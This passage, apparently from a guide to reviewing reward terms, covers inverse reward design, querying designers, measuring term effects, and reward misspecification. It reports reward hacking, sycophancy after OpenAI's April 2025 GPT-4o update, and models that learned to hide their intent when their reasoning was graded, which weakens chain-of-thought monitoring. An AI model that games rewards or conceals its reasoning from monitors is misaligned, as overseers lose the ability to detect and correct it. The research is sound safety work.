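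Small errors in the observed behaviour can be worse still. If a model's predictions change smoothly with the reward, as they do in the common models, there is no guarantee that the error in the inferred reward will be below 1. For example, when β is 2, designers who valued agreement at +0.01 would choose an agreeing reply over a plain one 50.5% of the time, and designers who valued it at −0.01 would do so 49.5% of the time. A tiny counting mistake would confuse the two, even though they are exact opposites on the scale.

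But the designers would lose only 0.01 per reply by confusing them, so the worst case on this scale need not be serious in practice. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a different measure of distance might give milder results, and that limiting the candidate rewards could avoid some of the problem cases if the true reward stays on the list. A reviewer who considers only −0.5, 0 and +0.5 has limited the candidates in this way, but risks leaving out the right number. Discounting doesn't matter if designers compare two single replies. Getting β wrong is also harmless in Skalse and Abate's setting, as long as it stays positive, because with unlimited data it only rescales the inferred reward. With one or two answers, though, an inflated β makes the reviewer overconfident.

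The main reply to such pessimism, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), came before their paper. It also found that a tiny error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But it showed that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model under an assumption called log-concavity, which roughly means that the log-probability of the person's behaviour has a single rounded peak as the reward varies. In experiments with several biases, and with real human behaviour, the inferred reward improved consistently as the model of the person did.

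Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have, and never establish whether log-concavity usually holds. These criticisms are fair to the proof but don't apply to the experiments, which concern typical cases. A method can improve steadily in typical cases without having a worst-case guarantee.

The type of mistake a person makes seems to matter more than how many they make. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that uses the right type of irrationality with inference that always assumes noisy but otherwise rational choices. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger, distant one. An observer who assumes they considered both concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much. Similarly,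 a reviewer who knows that designers tend to rank states by how pleasant they are, as most did in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, can read their numbers as rankings.

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions that researchers have tried to improve the model by adding detail by hand and by learning it from data. Their fuller study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that nobody can realistically remove all the ambiguity and misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. One support assistant's agreement term is quite a narrow domain, and the reviewer can also ask the designers what they intended, an option the theorems leave out.

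### Choosing which question to ask

Designers have limited patience, so it matters which questions they get. Mindermann and colleagues developed active inverse reward design to pick the question from which the reviewer can expect to learn most. In each question, the designer chooses the best of a small set of reward functions. The method scores each possible question by:

expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | intended reward)

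H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that everyone can predict has an entropy of 0. The first part of the formula therefore favours questions whose answers the reviewer can't predict. The second part subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the reviewer knew the intended reward, averaged over the candidates. Without it, the method could choose questions about options the designer is indifferent between, whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses and reveal nothing about the intended reward.

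Limiting the designer's options can reveal preferences that the final reward doesn't show. For instance, Alice's finished reward for buying plane tickets left her view of overnight flights unknown. To learn it, we can ask her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight, though she wants neither flight. She picks the second reward, which shows that she would pay to avoid flying overnight. With n possible rewards and a designer who never errs, a single choice among all of them has at most n outcomes. Repeated choices between pairs can rank them all, and there are n! possible rankings. For the three agreement weights, this gives six possible outcomes instead of three.

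Mindermann and colleagues propose two types of question. A discrete question lists a few complete rewards, and the designer can look at the behaviour each one produces. The method builds this list by repeatedly adding the reward that most increases the expected information. If the rewards differ in many weights, though, the designer may struggle to say which is better overall. A feature question avoids this by fixing most of the weights and letting the designer adjust one or a few of the others while watching how the behaviour changes. Fixing the weights helps because people can more easily say whether a weight produces good behaviour in a particular case than name a "true" weight in the abstract.

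The researchers tested the method on a flight-shopping task with 100 flights and on a 10 × 10 grid in which a robot seeks out warm objects and avoids cold ones. Each task had 20 features. They used the method to ask 20 questions about one training environment, then measured performance in 100 new ones. Even small, randomly chosen questions beat standard inverse reward design after about five answers, and choosing the questions actively improved the results substantially. Building a question's list of rewards one at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions. Feature questions were effective with a single adjustable weight.

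The method could also use questions about simple weighted sums to infer rewards with hundreds of interactions between features. But when the researchers wrongly restricted the candidate rewards to weighted sums, the method became confident of a reward that performed badly in new environments.

Mindermann and colleagues ran no user study. Their simulated designers made errors at exactly the rate the method assumed, so the tests avoid the misspecification that worries Skalse and Abate. Like standard inverse reward design, the method learns nothing about features missing from the training environment, so it could query the support designers about refunds only after somebody had added conversations in which customers ask for them.

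### One question for the support designers

Suppose, still as an illustration, that the reviewer shows the designers two replies that both fix a customer's problem. One gives the plain solution, and the other adds a sentence agreeing with what the customer said. The designers prefer the plain one. If w is the intended agreement weight and β is 2, the probability of this answer is:

P(plain) = 1 / (1 + exp(2w))

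Multiplying it by each earlier probability, and dividing by the total of 0.485, gives the new ones.

| Intended weight | Before the question | Probability of preferring the plain reply | Product | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.302 | 0.731 | 0.221 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.332 | 0.500 | 0.166 | 0.34 |
| +0.5 | 0.366 | 0.269 | 0.098 | 0.20 |

A single answer changed the probabilities more than the number in the reward file did. The weight the assistant trains on was the most likely candidate before that answer and is now the least likely.

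The answer gives much less evidence about whether the designers dislike agreement or just don't care. To distinguish these, the reviewer could, for instance, give the agreeing reply a slightly better chance of fixing the problem. Designers who don't care would then choose that reply, while those who dislike agreement enough would still refuse it.

The reviewer could also have calculated in advance how informative the question would be. The uncertainty about the agreement weight was 1.58 bits, and the question removes 0.11 bits on average. An equivalent question about refunds, with candidate weights of −0.3, 0 and +0.3, would remove only 0.04 bits, because the candidates are closer together and the designers' answers would be noisier. The selection rule would therefore put agreement first, but a finance officer might prefer to start with refunds, since they cost money and the training conversations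 never tested them. Expected information works well for choosing between questions about the same term, but a reviewer deciding which term to ask about should also consider how much harm a mistake would do.

### Finding situations where plausible rewards disagree

How much a designer's answer reveals depends on the situation the question describes. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) observe that designers usually write a reward for some environments, then revise it when it fails in a new one. Their method searches for such an environment before the designer runs into it. It keeps a set of plausible intended rewards and scores candidate environments by how much the designer's next revision should reduce uncertainty about which of them is right. The designer then writes a reward, either for the highest-scoring environment alone or for that environment and all the earlier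 ones together.

He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, with a reward of six weighted features. They compared the method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded roads. With simulated designers, it led to better driving on new roads than either alternative. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash. The crowded roads tended to repeat problems that earlier revisions had already solved.

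He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised rewards over four rounds. The experts' rewards caused the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when the method chose the environments. In several of the situations the experts rated most highly as edge cases, the car narrowly avoided another vehicle but committed none of the violations being counted, so a search for violations alone would have missed these situations. The study was small, and violations are only a partial measure of success because no one knows the reward each expert really wanted.

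The same idea works well for the support assistant. Leaving refunds aside, if a customer has misdiagnosed a fault that is easy to fix, correcting them has the higher expected reward under all three candidate weights, so this conversation can't distinguish between the weights. If the chance of a fix is only 40%, agreeing has the higher expected reward under a weight of +0.5, while correcting does under the other two. Showing the designers this second conversation would therefore help identify which weight they intended.

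Finding it requires a pool that contains such conversations. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the pool includes every kind of situation the system will meet after release. The support team's training conversations contain no mistaken customers, so the reviewer would have to look elsewhere, perhaps in the older project's logs. The search also takes a lot of computation, because it involves working out the best behaviour for every plausible reward in every candidate environment. He and Dragan leave open how to do this efficiently when finding each best behaviour requires a run of reinforcement learning.

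A revised reward may need a new feature, such as whether the company owes the refund. He and Dragan allow for this by enlarging the set of candidate rewards to include ones that use the new feature, then going back over all the earlier evidence. The old answers remain valid, but they usually provide no information about the new feature's weight.

### A separate reward for each environment

Designers often find that a change which fixes one environment breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a different reward for each environment instead. The method treats every one of these as evidence about a single intended reward and multiplies the evidence together:

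P(intended | all the rewards) ∝ P(reward 1 | intended) × P(reward 2 | intended) × ... × P(intended)

Each factor comes from inverse reward design and refers only to the environment for which the designer wrote that reward. Multiplying the factors is valid if the rewards are independent given the intended reward, meaning that the designer's mistakes in one environment don't carry over to the next.

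Ratner and colleagues tried this with 30 online participants who set reward weights for moving around a grid, and 60 who set them for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and planning with the result lost 69.8% less reward in new environments. In the grid task, participants' ease ratings rose from 2.35 with a single reward to 5.49 with separate ones.

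In further experiments, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features. It mostly disappeared when every environment contained all five, because participants still had to balance all of them at once. The method saved time with five environments, but not significantly with three, seven or nine. Participants took longer to find a reward that worked in environments where few rewards produce the right behaviour, but those environments revealed more about the intended reward.

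The study's main limitation as evidence about recovering intent is that it doesn't test whether people can work out what they want. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct route so that everyone would have the same goal, and participants only had to find weights that produced that route. The study therefore shows that people can turn a clear goal into numbers more easily when they do it in small pieces.

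Writing rewards separately can also expose a missing feature. Suppose the support designers write one reward for customers who are owed refunds and another for customers who aren't, and give refunds +0.3 in the first and −0.3 in the second. If the only candidates are single refund weights, combining the two rewards gives an estimate of around 0. That estimate leaves out the feature that the designers' clear policy depends on, which is whether the company owes the money.

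### Demonstrations, corrections and written specifications

Reviewers may already have evidence that was produced for other purposes. Support staff may have answered thousands of customers by hand, editors may have rewritten the assistant's drafts, and the project brief gives some indication of what the assistant is for. He and Dragan list demonstrations, corrections and language among the kinds of human input from which researchers have learned rewards, along with comparisons, ratings, advice and facial expressions. Reviewers can use the same kind of formula for most of these as for the written reward, asking how likely a person would have been to produce the evidence if they had wanted each candidate.

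A demonstration is a full example of good behaviour, such as a reply that an experienced support agent wrote. To use it, the reviewer has to decide which other replies the agent could have given. An agent with two minutes per customer didn't choose among all possible replies, and one whose bonus depends on customer ratings may agree with customers to earn it. Ratner and colleagues note that in complicated situations people can sometimes recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. For example, the designers might recognise the ideal reply to an angry, mistaken customer but be unable to write it.

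Corrections are easier to give, because people only have to improve what is in front of them. If an editor deletes "You're absolutely right" from a draft and changes nothing else, the evidence is much the same as in the worked question, since the editor has chosen the plain reply over the agreeing one. Leaving a phrase in place is weaker evidence that the editor approved of it, because the editor may have been in a hurry or thought the phrase too minor to change.

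A written specification can rule out several candidates at once without helping to choose among the rest. In its brief, the support team asks for accurate information. Suppose that the reviewer gives agreement with mistaken customers its own weight, and starts with a probability of one third for each of the values −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The reviewer then judges that a team wanting −0.5 or 0 would be ten times as likely to write that sentence as a team wanting +0.5. The probabilities become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. The brief almost rules out a reward for agreeing with mistaken customers, but doesn't help the reviewer choose between a penalty and no reward. A preference for the plain reply in a conversation with a mistaken customer would then move the probabilities to 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02.

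The factor of ten is a judgement, and other reviewers might choose three or thirty, but stating it lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on it. The reviewer also has to consider whether a designer chose the plain reply because they remembered the brief. If so, the two pieces of evidence overlap, and multiplying their factors counts the overlap twice.

### When sources or designers conflict

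Suppose a second support designer sees the same two replies and prefers the agreeing one. Updating on both answers gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.34 for weights on agreement of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The most likely weight is now 0, which would mean that the designers don't care about agreement, although each has just expressed a preference. The formula treats their disagreement as noise because it assumes that there is one intended reward, which people report with errors.

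Before combining the answers, the reviewer should check whether both designers had the same situation in mind. One may have pictured a customer who was right and wanted reassurance, and the other a customer who would go away with the wrong diagnosis. In that case they don't disagree, and the candidates need a separate weight for each situation. The designers may also know different things. A designer who learns that agreement makes customers less likely to try the correct fix may change their mind, and the later answer should then count for more than the earlier one.

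Some conflicts are between a person and a document, or between two documents. Tracing the origin of each source helps here too, since a copied reward file should carry less weight than a comparison that a designer considered yesterday. If the reviewer can't tell which source is wrong, it's safer to keep a wide spread of candidates, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend. The assistant's developers can then avoid training on the disputed point until they know more.

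If two informed designers still want different things, the team has no shared intention to infer. The reviewer can keep separate probabilities for each designer and show which decisions depend on the difference. Both might accept a weight of 0. If they wouldn't, whoever is responsible for the product has to choose.

Agreement between designers can also mislead. If a second designer independently preferred the plain reply, the probabilities would move from 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20 to 0.60, 0.31 and 0.10, but they should hardly move if the second designer only agreed after hearing the first. Collecting the answers separately, before any discussion, avoids this problem and takes no extra work.

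### Leading questions and invented answers

A reviewer who already believes that the agreement term is a mistake can easily get the designers to confirm it with a leading question, such as "Do you want the clean answer or the one that flatters the customer?" Suppose that half of all designers would go along with this wording whatever they wanted, and that the other half would answer as before. The probability of the plain reply is then 0.87, 0.75 or 0.63 for the three intentions, and that reply moves their probabilities only to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31, instead of 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20.

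If a designer chooses the agreeing reply despite the wording, the answer is as informative as it would have been after a neutral question, because only designers who ignored the wording could have given it. The probabilities become 0.16, 0.32 and 0.52 after either question.

Even a neutral question can create the preference it was meant to uncover. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study they cite, people said what they thought was the rational choice in a puzzle about risk, and some reversed their view after researchers argued for one of the answers. The support designers had never thought about the agreement term before the reviewer raised it, so they are probably especially easy to sway.

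The reviewer can get more reliable answers by showing complete replies without naming the term under review, varying which reply comes first, and offering "no preference" as an answer. Asking for the choice before the reasons keeps the designers from talking themselves into an answer. Repeating the question a week later, with a different customer and the replies in a different order, shows roughly how stable the answer is. If it changes, the reviewer can lower β for that kind of question or conclude that the designers have no settled view.

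An answer someone made up on the spot may still be good, and the designers can adopt it after thinking it over, as long as they treat it as a new decision.

### When the designers have left

Sometimes the original designers are unavailable. The older project's team may have moved to other companies, and a successor can say what the reward should do now but not what the designers intended. The reviewer then depends on records, and the most useful ones show what the designers rejected.

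In He and Dragan's account of reward design, each revision replaces a reward that worked in earlier tests and then failed in a new one. If the old reward is still in version control and the failure is in the bug tracker, the reviewer can run the old and new rewards on the case that caused the change. The resulting comparison between two behaviours is much like an answer to one of Mindermann and colleagues' questions, and it shows a preference that may not be apparent from the final reward alone. The reviewer should check that the change was a response to that failure, since programmers often put several unrelated edits into one revision.

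In the illustration, suppose the older project's history shows that somebody raised the agreement weight from 0.2 to 0.5 with the note "assistant arguing with angry callers". This is good evidence that the older team wanted fewer arguments, but weak evidence that they wanted the assistant to confirm wrong diagnoses, because a calmer tone might have satisfied them just as well. If the bug report includes the original calls, the reviewer can check whether the angry callers were right. If they were, agreeing with them would also have been accurate, so the older team never had to choose between agreement and accuracy, and the weight of 0.5 doesn't show which they would have chosen.

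A reviewer can ask a language model to read the records and answer as the departed designer would. The answers may suggest readings that the reviewer has overlooked, but they are based on the same records plus a general knowledge of people, so the reviewer shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

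## Measuring what an unreviewed term does

Knowing what the designers wanted doesn't show whether a term has any effect. A term that nobody wants can stay in a reward for years without changing which response scores best, and one that looks trivial in the file can determine how the system behaves. A team can measure a term's effect in four ways, listed here roughly from least to most effort. It can rescore saved outputs without the term, edit one attribute of an output and see how the score changes, retrain the system without the term, and compare the systems trained with and without it in situations that the training environment left out.

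### Rescoring saved outputs

If the team has logged each term's contribution separately, as Verma advises, rescoring takes only subtraction. The reviewer collects several responses to the same prompt, ranks them by total reward, subtracts the term's contribution from each total, and ranks them again.

In the training conversations from the support illustration, if two replies both fix the problem but only one agrees, the agreeing reply leads by 0.5, and removing the agreement term makes them tie. The removal never reverses a ranking, because a fix is worth more than agreement. Removing the refund term changes no scores in these conversations.

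The reviewer can learn more from conversations with mistaken customers, if the older project's logs contain any. Leaving refunds aside, agreeing with such a customer earns a reward of 0.5 and fixes nothing, while correcting them earns p on average, where p is the chance that the correction leads to a fix. Training therefore favours agreement when p is below 0.5, whereas without the unreviewed term it would favour correction whenever p is above 0.

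| | Hard fault (p = 0.4) | Easy fault (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for correcting | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score for agreeing, with the term | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score for agreeing, without the term | 0 | 0 |
| Better reply with the term | Agree | Correct |
| Better reply without the term | Correct | Correct |
| Pairs of single replies whose ranking changes | 60% | 10% |

Removing the term changes which behaviour training favours for hard faults but not for easy ones. The last row shows why counting changed rankings can mislead. Even with an easy fault, one correction in ten fails and scores 0, which ranks it below an agreeing reply until the reviewer removes the term. The ranking within those pairs then changes, even though the same kind of reply is still better overall. The reviewer can avoid this by averaging the scores of several attempts at each kind of reply before ranking them.

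The threshold of 0.5 also holds only if agreeing never helps. If half the customers who are told they are right then find the fix themselves, agreeing has an average reward of 1.0 and beats correction even at p = 0.9.

Rescoring only covers saved responses. If the current policy never flatters an angry customer, rescoring the log can't measure how much reward that flattery would get.

### Editing one attribute

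A learned grader returns a single number, so there may be no separate contribution to subtract. A reviewer could instead compare the average scores of responses that agree and responses that don't. But agreeing responses may also be warmer or better spelled, and the difference in averages would include the effects of those traits. It could be large even if agreement itself had no effect on the score.

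The obvious remedy is to have a language model rewrite each response so that only the attribute changes, then score both versions, but the model may change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) scrambled the spelling of 30% of the words in film reviews, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews began with "It" and scored −7.6 on an open-source reward model, while GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6. The two scores suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the review's score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, despite being told to change nothing else.

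Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time, back to its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites:

- If the original has the attribute: effect = score after two rewrites − score after one
- If the original lacks it: effect = score after one rewrite − score after two

GPT-4o's second rewrite restored "It" at the start of the review and left the spelling correct. This version scored −5.6, as the first rewrite had, so the measured effect of the vowel was 0. The rewriter's spelling corrections cancelled out because both versions in the comparison had been through it. Across the dataset, the double rewrite's estimates stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single rewrite and the simple comparison of averages showed increasingly large false effects.

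Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must be the same whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and effects on the reward must be additive, so that a typo lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. A support assistant's replies could easily violate the first assumption. A language model that removes "You're absolutely right" may also make the reply colder, then restore the warmth when it puts the agreement back. The double rewrite's estimate for agreement would then include the effect of warmth. The main protection against this is to read a sample of the rewrites, though the researchers acknowledge that judging rewrite quality is subjective.

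Adding an attribute can also have a different effect from removing it, so the method estimates the two separately. For a grader that favours agreement, a reviewer might find that removing agreement from warm replies lowers their scores only a little, while adding it to blunt replies raises their scores a lot.

On several leading reward models, the simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. The South Korean company NCSOFT designed one of these models to reduce several biases of another, including its preference for length. RATE's estimates suggested that the improvement was smaller than it appeared, and that the new model might also have started to penalise complexity.

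Reber and colleagues go further and suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That is probably too strong, because Fein and colleagues compared correct answers to maths problems with padded versions of the same answers, and the padding changed the scores from all five of their reward models. However, padding is a one-way edit, so it may have changed more than length.

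Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so most teams can afford the method. But it measures only what the grader rewards, and a small preference in the grader could have a large or negligible effect on a policy trained against it.

### Retraining without the term

An ablation directly measures a term's effect on the policy. The team trains one policy with the term and another without it, keeping the starting model, data and settings the same, and compares how they behave. The comparison needs a measure other than total reward, such as the share of problems that stay fixed a week later, because the two policies trained on different rewards. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

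The comparison also needs enough test cases. In another of Verma's experiments, an evaluation on 36 samples ranked the results differently from one on 500. If two policies each succeed half the time, their measured success rates will typically differ by about 12 percentage points on 36 independent cases and about 3 points on 500. Chance also affects training, so the team should train each version with several random seeds if it can.

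Even a clear difference between policies trained with and without the term can be misleading. If the team tuned the learning rate and the weights of the other terms with this term in place, the policy trained without it may do worse simply because those settings no longer suit the reward.

Terms that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 illustrates. OpenAI usually tests many small training changes independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that. The April update combined the thumbs-up signal with changes to memory and fresher data, among other changes. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account a few days later provisionally blamed the combined effect of the changes, as the first section described.

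The combined model also did well in automated evaluations generally, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday. OpenAI reports no training runs that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Still, the evidence supports testing terms together, using a measure that can detect the harm.

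A variation on the support illustration shows how testing one term at a time can fail. Suppose the reward contains "solved" and two copied signals, each adding 0.3 when the assistant agrees with a mistaken customer. The table gives the better reply for a fault that correcting the customer fixes 40% of the time and for a harder one that it fixes 25% of the time.

| Reward | Score for agreeing | Better reply at p = 0.4 | Better reply at p = 0.25 |
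|---|---|---|---|
| "Solved" only | 0 | Correct | Correct |
| "Solved" and either signal | 0.3 | Correct | Agree |
| "Solved" and both signals | 0.6 | Agree | Agree |

At p = 0.4, a team that adds each signal separately to "solved" will see no harm from either, and will then release an assistant that agrees with everyone. Removing one signal from the full reward would have revealed the problem. At p = 0.25, removing one signal would not reveal it, because the other is enough to keep the assistant agreeing. A team relying on that test would conclude that neither signal matters.

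Testing every combination of two terms, each on or off, takes four training runs, and with ten terms it takes 1,024. Rescoring saved outputs takes little enough compute that a team can try every combination that way first, then run training only for the combinations that change which reply scores higher.

### OpenAI's accidental grading of private reasoning

Sometimes the unreviewed part of a reward is an input. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) discloses that graders had read models' private reasoning during some training runs. OpenAI's policy is not to grade reasoning directly when it trains reasoning models, partly because of an earlier experiment described in its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). In that experiment, penalising a model for thinking about cheating didn't stop most of the cheating, and the model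 learned to hide its intent.

OpenAI found the error when it built a system to detect when a grader receives a model's reasoning and ran it on past training runs. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, which are complete attempts at a task, including the reasoning. It isn't clear whether the 1.5% is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only one part of it.

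The company then tried to measure the damage by comparing graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. This is a form of rescoring that removes an input instead of a term. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Access to the reasoning therefore had no easily measurable effect on the scores.

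OpenAI also tracked monitorability, or how useful a model's reasoning is to someone checking for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only a model's actions and outputs works far worse than monitoring its reasoning, so a loss of monitorability would make misbehaviour harder to detect. The monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

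In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning to see how much grading it takes to change the reasoning. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to grading than the training of any released model had. None of the amounts of grading tried changed the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The company concluded that there was no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading reasoning.

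OpenAI had sent a draft to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the conclusion and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. Its main objection is that an effect too small for these tests to detect could still matter over a very long training run.

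If two graders that don't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ, the comparison could easily miss an effect of the reasoning on 1% of scores. The review then describes a hypothetical case in which a model's reasoning mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only for those. If 1.5% of trajectories are affected, that is 15 in every million. The review gives ten times this figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The model might gradually learn not to mention the desire, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

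How much pressure this would put on the model depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI keeps confidential. Redwood Research guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, if the reasoning affected 1% of the faulty grader's scores, the affected trajectories would contain about 1.5 billion tokens. The calculation treats a weak effect on many trajectories as equivalent to a strong effect on proportionately fewer, which is plausible but unproven. OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly answer the objection, since they suggest that this much grading doesn't change the properties they measured. But a model's willingness to mention misaligned goals could change faster than its tone of confidence. Redwood Research puts the chance that the error taught the models to leave such things out at perhaps 3%.

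More data would help detect very small effects, but distinguishing a disagreement rate of 3.1% from one of 3.0% takes more than 200,000 scored outputs from each pair of graders. If the concern is a rare kind of reasoning, it would be more efficient to collect or write examples of it and compare the graders' scores on those alone.

Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed Anthropic's similar error with Claude Mythos. At a rate of 8%, about eight of those inputs would be faulty. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, there would be a 78% chance of at least one faulty input among the 100. An earlier Anthropic error affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples, so 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one.

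Redwood Research also proposes an automatic check that alters the reasoning in random trajectories, leaves everything else unchanged, and tests whether the reward changes. This edit test avoids the rewriting problem because the reasoning is a separate piece of text that a program can replace whole. The reward should not depend on the reasoning at all, so any change larger than the grader's ordinary randomness reveals a fault.

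### Situations outside the training environment

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin would distinguish these two behaviors, which look the same in any test on the original levels.

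An ablation can fail for the same reason. Suppose the support team trains one assistant with the agreement term and one without it, then compares them on the usual conversations, in which the customer is always correct. Both assistants fix the same number of problems. The team also needs to test both with customers who are mistaken and customers who want refunds, including refunds the company doesn't owe. Running a trained policy on new conversations takes little compute, but someone has to write the conversations and judge the replies, and the team needs both trained versions to attribute a difference to the term.

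The new conversations should fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose the team writes 100 with mistaken customers, 70 with easy faults (p = 0.9) and 30 with hard ones (p = 0.4). Without the agreement term, the assistant corrects everyone and fixes 63 + 12 = 75 problems. With the term, an assistant that has learned to maximise its reward corrects the 70 and agrees with the 30, so it fixes only 63. The average chance of a fix is 75%, which is above the threshold of one half, so a reviewer who used only that average would have predicted no harm. Reporting the results for easy and hard faults separately would show that the whole loss of 12 fixes comes from the hard ones.

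Interpreting these numbers requires assuming that the assistant would learn to correct mistaken customers if the reward favoured it. If training contains no mistaken customers, neither version could have learned this, and the test measures whatever habits carry over from other conversations. In that case, the team should repeat the ablation with mistaken customers in the training data.

### Harm that appears only in more capable systems

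A term can also pass every test on one model and cause harm in a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area. They then trained policies of different sizes on each faulty reward and scored the policies by the intended reward.

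In one traffic task, the intended reward favoured short average commutes, but the faulty one favoured high average speed. Small models had the car they controlled merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed traffic. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp. Cars on the highway, which outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But the passengers on the ramp were stuck, and the average commute became longer.

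As models grew, five of the nine faulty rewards led to worse results by the intended reward, and in four of those the change was sudden. Smaller models' results gave little warning of it, and neither did correlation, since the faulty and intended rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases that went wrong. The other four did no harm as models grew, but one of them, which gave too little weight to smooth flying in the Atari game, led to worse results by the intended reward after longer training. A team should therefore vary more than model size.

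The support illustration can produce the same pattern. Suppose a weaker assistant can't tell hard faults from easy ones, so it has to treat all 100 mistaken customers alike.

| Assistant | What the reward favours | Reward over 100 conversations | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell hard faults from easy ones | Correct everyone | 75 | 75 |
| Can tell them apart | Correct the 70, agree with the 30 | 78 | 63 |

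Under the same reward function, the stronger assistant scores higher but helps fewer people. An ablation of the agreement term on the weaker assistant would have found no effect, because that assistant corrects everyone with or without the term. Greater capability can also remove the harm. If the stronger assistant could fix 60% of the hard faults, correcting would score higher than agreeing in every conversation, and the term would no longer affect these customers.

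Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Each of their detectors scored under 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Pan and colleagues used models that were tiny by current standards, and the newer evidence is less systematic. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that, as it trained more capable reasoning models, they became better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and rewards, and carried out complex reward hacks in coding. Its paper, *CoT Monitoring*, calls the trend anecdotal and doesn't isolate the effect of capability the way Pan and colleagues did, by holding the reward fixed and changing the model. A team that tests a term on a small model to save money should therefore repeat at least the rescoring and the outside situations on the full-sized model, and again whenever it uses the reward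 to train a stronger one.

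## Which terms can be removed without changing the goal

Measuring a term's effect shows only what the term did in the situations tested. For one family of terms, a theorem guarantees that deletion leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, including untested ones. The support assistant's two copied terms are not in this family. As with most terms, whether they can be deleted safely depends on the rest of the reward and on what the system can do.

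### Potential-based shaping

Designers add shaping terms to speed up learning, but a careless one can change what the system learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, which roughly measures how promising the state is. At each step, the term adds

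γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a reward, and moving back costs about as much.

Adding or deleting a term of this form never changes which policy is best. To see why, add up its contributions over an endless run that starts in state s0:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + ... = −Φ(s0)

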